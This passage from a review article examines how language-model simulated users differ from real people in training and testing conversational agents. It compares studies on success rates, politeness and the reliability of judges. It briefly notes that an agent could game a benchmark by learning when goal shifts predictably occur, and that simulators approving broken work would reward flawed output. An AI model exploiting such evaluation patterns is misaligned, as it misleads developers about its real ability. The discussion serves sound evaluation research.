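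Of the 54 test cases with a shift, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B completed 46 (85.19%) and Claude Sonnet 4, the comparison model, completed 39 (72.22%). Part of the advantage may come from learning the required answer format, in which the agent labels each action. On the simpler cases, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score for these labels from 44% to almost 100%. The shifts are also predictable, because they always come right after the agent's first successful message and the core need usually stays the same, as when someone who wants a chair asks for an additional feature. An agent could do well by learning this sequence without learning to recognise a change of mind at any other time.

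### What researchers tell simulated users

Every method above depends on a language model that plays the user.

| Method | Player of the user | How the user behaves |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | GPT-4o-mini | Pursues a hidden goal and imitates the style of the user's earlier messages |
| DiscoverLLM | Gemini 3 Flash | Names only wishes that replies have brought up |
| Intent-OPSD | Qwen3.6-27B | Reveals at most one piece of the task per message |
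| ChronosBench | GPT-4.1 | Adds details gradually and, in harder cases, changes the need once |

Intent-Eval's prompt describes the user as "inherently lazy" and in a hurry, and instructs the model to write short messages, never ask a question and never reveal the same piece twice. The changes come from a fixed script, with sentences like "Let it change as proposed." Chen and colleagues inspected 2,345 simulated messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey a piece of the task did so correctly. This shows that the model followed its instructions, but not that people write like this. A real customer might say "hm, two could be enough, let me think" and never return to the subject.

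### How far they differ from people

Few studies had directly compared simulated and real users in conversation when *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) appeared. The most thorough comparison since then is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

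The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were mostly more cooperative. The simulated customers put more details into each message, whereas a person might open with just a first name and a request for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of the messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. People also complained when something went wrong, while simulated customers tended to quietly try another approach.

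More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, results and ratings, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation did not close the gap. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made some behaviour more human but lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

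Simulated users often judge the agent in training as well, and they are unreliable at this too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did, and was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic check also often differed from participants' judgments. Participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from known errors in that version of τ-bench.

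The gap also varies with the task and the speaker. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

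The usual quality scores for simulated users miss serious faults, so researchers can't easily weed out bad ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real sessions in which people had built things like web apps and games with an agent. They then introduced ten faults into the simulated user, such as pursuing a different goal, stating all its requirements at the start or approving broken work. They tested three existing sets of quality measures, including one from SWE-Together, whose count of user corrections the previous section described. Each set detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores even favoured the users that approved broken work. In training, such a user would reward an agent for delivering a shop that sells the same slot twice.

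The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but they designed both the faults and the measures, and some of the differences were small. One part of the set missed simulated users that stopped too early, because the ordinary simulated users wrote more messages than real people and cutting them off made them look more realistic.

### Which results would hold with real users

Absolute success rates are the least likely to carry over to real users, because they depend on who plays the user. Large differences between conditions in one study are more likely to hold if both use the same simulated user. For example, a less tidy user than Intent-Eval's is unlikely to make it easier for a model to piece a task together from several messages. A difference of a few points between two agents means little if another simulated user could shift either score by 9 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues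 suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

If simulated users are too patient, the finding that answers help agents still holds, because the information is just as useful whatever the user's mood. But an agent trained with these users would ask too many questions, because the best number is lower for people who tire of being asked.

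Users that are too well informed distort training in a similar way. Suppose the agent is 70% sure about the tickets, asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, and the director has a 25% chance of knowing the answer. Asking then has an expected reward of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.70 − 0.1 = 0.675, slightly less than the 0.70 for guessing. An agent trained with users who always know the answer would ask anyway, because asking those users earned 0.90. DiscoverLLM partly avoids this problem because its users often can't answer.

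Too much consistency mostly affects claims about changing goals. Models that lose track of a clearly stated change will probably also lose track of a vague one. But gains on clearly stated changes, such as Intent-OPSD's, may shrink when people hint at a change, contradict themselves or forget what they decided.

Two of the training methods have also been tested with people, both on short writing tasks. In CollabLLM's study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained one. Some complained that it asked them "to repeat information I had already given it". In DiscoverLLM's study of 75 people, 84% of those with the trained model rated the conversation 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% of those with the untrained one. If the study's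 three groups were equal in size, that is a difference of one person.

Kim and colleagues also checked the 75 conversations for users who reversed an earlier preference and found only four. This supports their assumption that users add wishes without withdrawing any, at least when the task is a story or poem that takes about 15 minutes. But with so few reversals, they could hardly test how the trained model responds to someone who, like the museum director, sees a draft and drops something she had asked for.
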